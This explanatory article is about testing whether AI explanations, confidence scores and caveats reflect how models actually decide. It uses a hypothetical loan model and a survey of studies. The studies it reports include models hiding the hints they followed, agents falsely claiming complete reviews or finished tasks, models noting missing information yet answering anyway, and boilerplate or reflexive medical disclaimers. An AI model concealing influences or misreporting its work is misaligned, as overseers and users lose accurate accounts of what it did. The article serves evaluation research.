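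For the bank, Young's comparison of the reasoning with the final answer may matter more. A simple keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. It may just be that nobody asked for a list of influences and a short answer leaves most things out. Either way, if the loan officer and the letter-writing model receive only the explanation field, the bank has to score that field and not the reasoning behind it.

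Newer models disclose some influences, but how often depends on where the influence comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Their prompts contained clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. Each clue was in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned, and it either stated the preference directly or implied it through emails or notes. An explanation passed only if the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

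All 15 models disclosed a clue less often when it came from a tool than when identical wording appeared in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools in how often models followed a clue without disclosing it for seven models, and widened it for four. For several of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they silently followed clues in the user's message more often. If the bank's system retrieves documents, the bank should plant its hints in those documents as well as in the prompt.

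Crude hints are also losing their effect. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. The post disputes the conclusion that hint tests no longer work. But testers now have to report how many decisions the hint changed, because a disclosure rate based on a dozen cases is very weak evidence.

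### Influence that passes through the explanation

The branch manager's note might have affected the decision less directly, by making the model look harder for problems and write about the applicant's debts. That text could then have led the model to decline. The explanation would be incomplete because it omits the note, but it would still have helped produce the decision.

To check this, the bank can take the 125 refusals that didn't give the note as a reason, remove the note from each file, keep the explanation the model wrote with the note present, and ask the model for a new decision. If nearly all of them remain refusals, the note influenced the decisions mainly through the explanation. If most return to "approve", its influence did not pass through the explanation.

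*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses mediation analysis and attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests to incompleteness. The difference between an unfaithful explanation and an incomplete one matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the stated reasoning affects the answer, but it matters less for the refusal letter, which would omit the same fact either way.

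### Predicting decisions from the explanation

If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Like loan screening, most of the tasks asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The models gave their explanations before the answer in some cases and after it in others.

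A second model saw the first model's answer for one person and had to predict its answer for another whose profile differed in at most two features. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a tester predicts the bank's decisions on 200 altered applications and gets 150 right without the explanations and 162 right with them. Accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.81, so the gain is 0.06 / 0.25, or 24%.

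Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37% over 7,000 pairs of cases. No explanation could have reached 100%, because the models' own answers varied between runs. For Qwen3-32B, perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have given a gain of 77.8%, and its explanations gave 35.6%.

Some of this gain may not come from any insight into the model that made the decision. When Mayne and colleagues replaced its explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average gain for the strongest models in each family fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Most of the benefit was therefore available from any capable model's explanation of the same answer. The remaining difference of 2 to 4 points is statistically reliable, and they take it as evidence that a model's explanations contain information about that model that other models' explanations lack.

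Between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to go straight and said it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The choice of predictor also affects the result. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a predicting model can bypass the explanation. At the bank, a predictor might assess the loan application directly and hardly use the explanation, which would make a good explanation look useless. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and models as predictors, and the bank could do the same by having loan officers make predictions alongside a model.

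An explanation may also imply a specific change that the tester can make. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The system identified the variable names "max" and "min" as a possible cause, and after it changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars.

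Karvonen and colleagues also used the results of these experiments to train models to explain their own behavior. The explanations helped weak predictors, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong predictors. In another test, models trained to predict their own behavior did no better than different models trained on the same data. This result does not support Mayne and colleagues' inference that models have self-knowledge, although the test involved only two small models and a different task.

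At the bank, a tester could delete the two missed payments from the application and run it again. If the model still declines, the explanation could still be true, since the debts might be enough for a refusal on their own. The tester should also remove the debts alone, and then both. If the model declines all four versions, neither stated reason was needed for the refusal.

### Reasoning that the model needs

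Reasoning can still be useful evidence despite these results. METR, an organization that tests AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a chain of thought is more like a scratchpad that helps the model with difficult work than a story about how it reached its answer. A scratchpad can leave out a lot and still contain the steps the model needed.

METR gave models questions they couldn't answer without a clue, and using the clue sometimes required written reasoning. When it did, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue (METR, *June August 2025 progress report*, 2025). A clue such as a professor's opinion takes no work to follow, so a model can use it without writing anything down.

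*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extended this kind of test to eleven models. It hid the hint in a puzzle or calculation that a model had to solve before it could use the hint. How much a model needed written reasoning depended on both the model and the task. Most of the models needed it to multiply long numbers, but GPT-5.5 needed it only partly and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed it. Even when models could have solved the problem without writing out their reasoning, they tended to write it out unless told to conceal it.

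The opposing view is that people read too much into chains of thought. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did. Both views can be true, because a chain of thought can contain a calculation the model needed and still omit other influences on the answer.

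This defense of reasoning probably helps least with ordinary loan applications. A current model can likely compare a few debts with a salary without writing anything down, so the bank can't assume that the explanation contains work the model needed. The bank could check by turning off the reasoning, removing the explanation field, and counting how many more decisions change than when it reruns the same applications unaltered. Applicants with irregular income from several businesses are harder, because the model may have to add up many payments before it can decide. If the bank inserts an error into that sum and the decision changes in the expected direction, it has good evidence that the written calculation mattered, although the model may still have left the branch manager's note out of its explanation.

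## Testing whether limitation statements hold a decision back

A confidence score of 80 is a general estimate of how likely the decision is to be right. The bank's limitations field describes a specific condition under which nobody should rely on the decision without checking further, such as "No payslips on file; the income figure comes from the applicant." A tester can add or remove payslips and check whether the caveat appears only when they are missing, and whether the recommendation changes too.

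### Removing the payslips

Suppose the bank adds a third option, "request documents", because a model that can only approve or decline has no good way to hold back. It takes 500 applications that include payslips and that the model approved, since those approvals depend on the income being real. It deletes the payslips from a copy of each, leaves the stated income alone, and runs both versions. The figures are invented:

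| Version of the application | Records with a caveat about payslips | Recommendation is "request documents" |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips on file | 10 | 5 |
| Payslips removed | 460 | 30 |

The caveat easily passes the first test. The recommendation does badly on the second, because removing the payslips produced only 25 extra requests for documents. In at least 430 records, the model's output included a note that the payslips were missing but no request for them.

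The two tests together have four possible outcomes:

| | Recommendation changes with the payslips | Recommendation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Caveat appears only when payslips are missing** | The model reports the problem and acts on it | The model reports the problem and ignores it |
| **Caveat is the same either way** | The model acts on the problem, but the caveat gives no sign of it | The caveat is boilerplate |

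Boilerplate is the main failure to look for. If every record contains "This assessment relies on information from the applicant and may be incomplete", the sentence stays true however a tester changes the file, so it can't help a loan officer decide which applications to check. A scoring rule that only rewarded disclaimers would give boilerplate a perfect score. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people's questions, avoids this by penalizing missing disclaimers and also withholding full marks for needless ones.

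People also write boilerplate limitations sections. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites evidence that 27% of biomedical papers don't discuss limitations, and that other authors list generic or minor weaknesses while avoiding deeper ones. Models learn from text like this, so a fluent limitations section is weak evidence that the model looked for problems.

Passing both tests wouldn't show that the written caveat affected the decision, because the missing payslips could have caused both the caveat and the request for documents. To find out, the bank has to edit the caveat itself, as it did for the reviewing model.

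### Causal caution in business advice

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied the caveat that correlation doesn't prove causation, which business advice often needs. The experiment used six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In one, consultants wrote reports 40% faster after their firm introduced AI tools, but the firm might have improved its workflow at the same time.

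Each scenario had an academic version, which asked whether the data showed that AI had caused the improvement, and a business version, which asked for management advice. Four models answered each version ten times, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, also scored all the answers from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem such as a missing comparison group. In a second experiment, Okumura collected new answers to the business version and followed each with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

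| Model | Cautious, academic question | Cautious, business request | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Okumura concludes that requests for practical advice suppress a caution that the models are able to express. The follow-up results show that the models could express it. The evidence for suppression is weaker, because five of the six business requests left out the data given in the matching academic questions. One academic question described a department that held fewer meetings after adopting AI agents. In the matching business request, the user said only that the company wanted to adopt AI agents and asked where to start. Okumura treats the data as shared background, but every trial was a separate session, so the model did not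 have the data when it answered those five requests.

The one business request that kept the data drew a cautious answer 34 times out of 40. The other five, which left the data out, drew only one cautious answer in 200. The request with the data was also for help judging the evidence, while the others were for help with a plan or a pitch. Okumura thinks this difference in purpose explains the result. It may, but the missing data would explain it too, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. An answer can hardly include a warning that a correlation might mislead if the model wasn't shown the correlation, though a careful adviser might still have questioned the plans, several of which took AI's benefits for granted.

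The follow-up has a similar weakness because it mentions causal relationships, which comes close to asking for the caveat by name. A neutral request to reconsider would have shown how much of the recovery came from the hint rather than from a second look.

We also don't know whether the recommendations changed. Okumura scored only the caution, so a model could have added a paragraph about comparison groups and still advised the company to go ahead. To measure the caution's effect, someone would have to sort the advice given before and after the follow-up into, say, "adopt", "run a trial first" and "don't adopt", and count the changes.

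### Medical disclaimers

Most research on caveats in model outputs concerns medicine, and much of it measures how often the caveats appear. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count.

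| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

They also report that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The unweighted average for the four 2025 models is about 10%.

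Newer studies still find disclaimers in AI answers, but their frequency varies widely. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models and found a disclaimer in 11%. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, 82.8% of answers to text questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers about images.

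A falling disclaimer rate isn't necessarily bad, because a disclaimer attached to every answer doesn't help readers tell good answers from bad ones. It matters more whether the remaining disclaimers appear on the answers that need them.

Flathers and colleagues described the same case as a clinician, a relative or the patient might, which helps show whether a warning is boilerplate. A warning that the model isn't a doctor is more useful to a patient than to a psychiatrist. The models gave it in 14% of answers to patients and relatives and 6% of answers to clinicians. DeepSeek V4 Pro never gave it to clinicians but included it in 28% of answers to patients. Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 87% of answers to clinicians and 91% of answers to patients, which is close to pure boilerplate.

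*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice to see a doctor follows the urgency of the case. Four models answered 227 real patient questions, which two people had sorted by urgency. All four gave stronger advice for more urgent cases, so they pass part of the first test. But 97% of all answers included some recommendation to see a professional, even though a third of the questions were low-urgency ones for which self-care or waiting would do. About 85% of all answers were outright referrals. Even if every milder answer went to a low-urgency patient, more than half of the answers to those patients must have been outright referrals.

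Disclaimers can also be accurate or inaccurate warnings about the answers they accompany. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, checked this by rating each answer for potential harm. DeepSeek R1 attached a disclaimer to all five of its answers about dry eye, none of which was harmful, but to none of its five answers about sudden double vision, all of which were potentially harmful. Across the ten cases, its disclaimers had almost no relation to harm, while ChatGPT-4o's were slightly more common where its answers were safer. The ChatGPT-4o pattern may be chance with only ten cases, but a patient couldn't have used either model's disclaimers to identify the potentially harmful answers.

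*Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* suggests one reason disclaimers are so poorly targeted. In that study, disclaimers clustered by date and by chatbot, and were more closely related to software changes than to the patient's complaint.

None of these studies measured whether a disclaimer changed the advice beside it. Flathers and colleagues come closest, with caveats that state when a treatment is appropriate. Their models often mentioned deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but 382 of those 408 answers limited it to patients whom other treatments had failed. When asked separately to rate it as a first choice on a scale from −3 to +3, the models gave it −1.8, which is consistent with that limit. A direct test would add two failed treatments to the patient's history and check whether the recommendation becomes firmer.

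### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Questions with missing information allow a stricter version of the second test, because the right response is to abstain. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaced the correct option in clinical multiple-choice questions with "insufficient information." Most models still picked a wrong answer. This result alone doesn't show whether they failed to detect the problem or detected it and answered anyway.

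The models' written reasoning helps to separate the two. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models expressed uncertainty while they worked and then gave a definitive answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the gap in two open models that they had already trained on questions with missing premises:

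| Model | Noticed that information was missing | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 52.7% |

Assuming the models abstained only after detecting the problem, each one still answered in nearly a fifth of the cases where it had detected it. This is direct evidence of how a caveat relates to a decision, and it parallels the bank's records that note missing payslips but approve the loan.

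Gu and colleagues almost closed the gap by training the models to judge first whether a question was answerable, and to stop immediately if it wasn't. A model lost a point in training for abstaining on an answerable question, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything. The bank could also put its limitations field first, but that alone might achieve much less. Their training also rewarded the models for acting in line with their own judgment, which a change to a schema doesn't do.

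### What AI agents admit in their reports

An AI agent that writes a report after an hour of work has to describe its own shortcomings, such as files it never opened. A tester can compare the report with a log of what the agent did.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and report the scope of each review. The agents left files unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. They admitted this in 152 of those reports, didn't mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. The study measured how accurately the reports stated their limits, and about 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews failed to disclose the unread files. The agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about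 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Reports that admit problems are more trustworthy than reports that list none. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build other agents and compared the builders' final reports with the record. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record, and all nine reports that the record didn't support claimed success. An auditor with limited time should therefore check the reports that list no problems.

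Even an honest report can leave out a lot. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that readers could answer 52.0% of questions about the state of a task from the agent's reports, compared with 92.7% from the full record. The largest group of missing facts were those the agent had mentioned in too little detail.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives some evidence that in many cases agents hand over work with problems they have identified and had time to work on. In 52% of failed programming steps, the agent reported the step as complete without naming any problem. In another 26%, it named specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Some of the agents that named a problem may have been unable to fix it, but only 3% of reports on failed steps gave the time limit as a reason for stopping.

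### A warning on a police report

People ignore caveats too, as in a well-documented face recognition case in Detroit. White (2024) reported for the Associated Press that software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driver's license photo as a likely match for a man on a watch store's 2018 security video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for thirty hours. H2O's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*, part of an online law casebook, describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face recognition match.

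Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2020 that the police had a document naming Williams that carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest. The warning was correct, but it was standard text that would have appeared whether the photo was sharp or blurred. So it gave the detective no reason to doubt this match more than any other.

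Like the insurer's gate, a numerical safeguard can exist on paper without stopping anything. In 2018, Amazon recommended that police using its face recognition software set a confidence threshold of 99%. The following year, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold.

Detroit police could appear to heed the warning by finding a second piece of evidence, usually a photo lineup. But the software picks people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may choose the same person because of that resemblance. *Facial Recognition*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, calls this a "rigged lineup" and says it lay behind every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit. The caveat also has to reach whoever makes the decision. The ACLU represented Williams, whose lawsuit alleged that the detective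 misled the judge who approved the arrest by leaving information out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

Detroit changed its facial recognition policy before the case ended. The police chief announced new rules in August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking (WFIN's *Man gets $300K settlement after wrongful accusation; cops change facial recognition technology*). The department told Michigan Public for *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that a match now needed three sign-offs before investigators could use it, and could serve only as a tip.

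The settlement of June 2024 paid Williams $300,000 and attached consequences to the old warning. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* lists its main terms:

- Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a lineup based solely on a match, without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
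- The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of color.
- An audit must cover every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The ban on lineups matters most here because it stops police from satisfying the warning with evidence that depends on the original match. Examiners must also tell detectives, courts and lawyers what made a particular search less reliable. This replaces a standard disclaimer with a caveat that can differ between a sharp photo and a blurred one.

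A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until mid-2028. The new rule is also much easier to test than the printed warning was. An auditor can take every arrest that followed a face recognition search, set aside the match and any lineup based on it, and see whether the remaining evidence links the person to the crime.

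## Testing whether reviewers are misled

A tester can give a model the same record twice with different confidence scores, but a loan officer who sees the same record twice will remember it. Tests on human readers therefore usually compare groups of people, which makes them noisier than tests on models. Testers also need to measure what readers believe about the system, because a bank that misunderstands how its decisions are made may remove the wrong safeguards.

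### Two ways of being misled

Suppose the bank's model approves a loan it should have declined and reports a confidence of 90. The confidence field has misled the loan officer if they accept the approval because of that score but would have caught the mistake without it.

The officer may also believe that the score helped produce the decision, for example that the system would have declined the application if the score had been 40. If the score has no effect on the decision, that belief is false, even when the decision is right.

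These errors can occur separately. An officer might know that the score plays no part in the decision and still find it reassuring, which is reasonable if the scores are calibrated. Another might wrongly believe that the system acts on its own notes about missing payslips, but check every payslip anyway. The first error harms individual loan decisions, while the second matters more when someone judges the system as a whole, such as a manager who cuts the number of reviewers because the model "already takes its confidence into account".

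### A test that measures both

The bank could measure both errors with two versions of its system that look the same on screen. In each version, the model writes a decision and then a confidence score. In the driving version, code changes "approve" to "decline" if the score is below 70. In the inert version, nothing uses the score. The test would go like this:

1. Assign loan officers at random to three groups. One sees no score, one uses the driving version, and one uses the inert version.
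2. Give each group 30 practice applications, so that officers have a chance to notice how scores and decisions go together.
3. Show everyone the same 24 approvals, half of them wrong. Pick cases with scores of at least 70 on which both versions agree, so that the two groups with scores see identical screens.
4. Ask the officers to accept each approval or send it back.
5. Only then ask the groups with scores: "If the score had been 40 and the application had been the same, would the system still have approved it?"

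The last question is saved for the end because it draws attention to the score and could change how officers use it. The tester finds the right answer by overwriting the score in each version. With the score overwritten, the version in which it drives the decision would have declined all of these applications, while the version in which it has no effect would have approved them.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar balance of right and wrong answers. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of five conditions and saw eight physics, chemistry and maths problems, exactly four of which the AI had solved correctly. This split ensures that every participant sees wrong answers, whereas most would see none if the AI were right 95% of the time. But people who notice so many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would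 be at work.

The bank's results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Group | Wrong approvals accepted | Right approvals accepted | Said a score of 40 would have changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 40% | 80% | Not asked |
| Score drives the decision | 52% | 88% | 81% (correct) |
| Inert score | 51% | 87% | 76% (incorrect) |

The inert score made officers accept 11 percentage points more of the wrong approvals and 7 points more of the right ones. The score therefore made them more trusting in general without helping them tell good decisions from bad.

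The last column measures the second error. About three quarters of the officers' answers about the inert score were wrong. Someone who assumes that every score matters would answer correctly in the driving group, so the 81% accuracy there is weak evidence of understanding. The 5-point gap between the groups better measures what the officers learned from practice. A control question about something plainly irrelevant, such as the record number, would identify officers who say that any change would matter.

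Answers from one officer tend to resemble each other, so 12 answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from 12 people. A standard correction gives the effective number of answers:

effective number = n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of officers, k is the number of answers from each, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers from the same officer. With 100 officers per group, 12 wrong approvals each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,200 answers in a group carry about as much information as 375 independent answers. The 95% interval for the 11-point increase runs from about 4 to 18 points. With ten officers per group, it would run from about −11 to 33 points. Several of the best-known experiments in this field had groups of about ten.

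### Explanations with no content

Research on empty explanations started with an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the person had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the person was in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with a diet app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, one got placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and one got explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional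 values and the system's certainty.

| People out of ten who… | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The gap in reported trust between no explanation and the placebo is too large to be likely by chance. The salad result is weaker because, if the placebo had no effect, a difference at least as large as 0 versus 4 in either direction would still occur about one time in eleven. For this reason, Eiband and colleagues present their results as descriptive.

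The placebo also contained a claim that the group without explanations never saw, that people would get "the best result with the recommendation". All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to that claim and not to the mere presence of an explanation.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a placebo group as well as a group with no explanation. Without the placebo group, a researcher can't tell whether people responded to what an explanation said or just to being given one. For a human reader, this is much like the difference between the effect of asking an AI to fill in a confidence or limitation field and the effect of the value it enters.

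Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several studies of placebo explanations. In one, the placebos raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when people thought a machine had. In another, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. The paper also describes earlier work by the same team on chess puzzles, in which people did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebos. A placebo may therefore score as well as a real explanation on a trust questionnaire but help people less when they have to use what they learned.

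People also seem to resist empty explanations when they can see that the system is bad. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) included random explanations unrelated to the classifier's decisions. Adding an explanation, random or not, never increased self-reported trust. It lowered trust in the most accurate classifier and did not change trust in the least accurate one, which people already distrusted. A loan officer who rarely learns whether a loan was repaid has much less chance to notice that a system is bad.

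### An explanation that left out race

Unlike a placebo, which gives no reasons, an explanation can give plausible reasons that aren't the real ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students. They built a model that predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime, and deliberately made it use race and gender. In an earlier survey, 47 students had said these were the features they most wanted such a model to leave out. The model used neither of the features they most wanted it to include, which were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

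The researchers then generated three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that imitated the model. In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would trust the model |
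|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 2 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so these percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be chance. The explanations agreed with the model about equally often, so accuracy can't explain the differences in trust. As reasons for their answers, the students mostly cited whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

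An explanation can match a model's predictions this well and still name the wrong factors when the factors are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove it with a simple case. Let x₁ and x₂ be two facts about a defendant that always have the same value:

model: predict 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

explanation: predict 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The explanation agrees with the model every time but uses a different feature. If x₂ is race and x₁ is a feature that closely follows race, such as zip code, the explanation hides the model's use of race. Changing x₂ alone would expose the difference, because only the model's prediction would change.

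Lakkaraju and Bastani warned the students beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw explanations without race or gender trusted the model anyway. Letting people question the system may work better than a warning. Six other students could ask for different explanations, including how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to estimate the benefit, but the idea is consistent with the mathematics, since asking about race directly is a way to find out whether it matters.

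### What a confidence score does to reviewers

Confidence scores have a more consistent effect on people than explanations do. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made a guess, saw information from an AI, and then chose between their own guess and the AI's.

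Half of the participants saw how often the AI was right on similar cases, as a number out of 10. They switched to the AI's guess more often than the others when the AI's confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. The others switched about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern was the same when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's guess.

These scores were well calibrated, so participants were right to follow them, but their final accuracy didn't improve. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. A low score didn't help participants who had no better answer. A loan officer who can call an employer to check a salary might gain more from the same score.

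In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a chart of how much each fact about the person had contributed to the AI's guess. The chart had no visible effect on when people switched. Only nine people saw the charts, so this is much weaker evidence than the result for confidence scores.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested inaccurate confidence scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked three groups of 42 people to identify cities from photos. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

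| Average confidence shown | AI advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice | People who recognized the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 28.6% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | Does not apply |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26.2% |

Shifting the average confidence score by 10 points changed how often people adopted the advice by 13 to 17 points, even though the quality of the advice stayed the same. Inflated scores raised the study's rate of misuse (adopting wrong advice) from 28.2% to 41.3%, which is good evidence for the first kind of error. Most people thought the miscalibrated scores were about right.

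In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on every practice photo. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their results were no better overall. They trusted the AI's predictions less, even though the predictions were as accurate as before.

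### Hedges and length

Many systems express confidence in words instead of numbers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed uncertainty, people relied less on wrong ones and answered more accurately themselves, particularly if the hedge was in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"). In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, numerical scores had not improved people's decisions.

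The exact words matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences mean little. But "pretty sure" and "quite sure" are 40 points apart, and a model might well use them interchangeably. If the bank's explanation field contains such phrases, a random choice between them could affect whether an officer checks the case.

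*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the hedging experiment most relevant to inert fields. Its 301 participants estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. In the first experiment, participants read the model's ordinary explanations. The table compares how well their estimates and the model's own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, again using AUROC (0.5 is chance).

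| Model and questions | Model's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about their own reliability, and very little of it reached the people reading their explanations.

In the second experiment, the models first chose an answer. The researchers then prompted them to write an explanation that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of the probability the model had assigned to its answer. The wording therefore had no effect on the answer and no connection to the model's actual uncertainty. It still strongly affected people's confidence in the answers, which was lowest when the explanation sounded unsure and highest when it sounded sure. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence,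 but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

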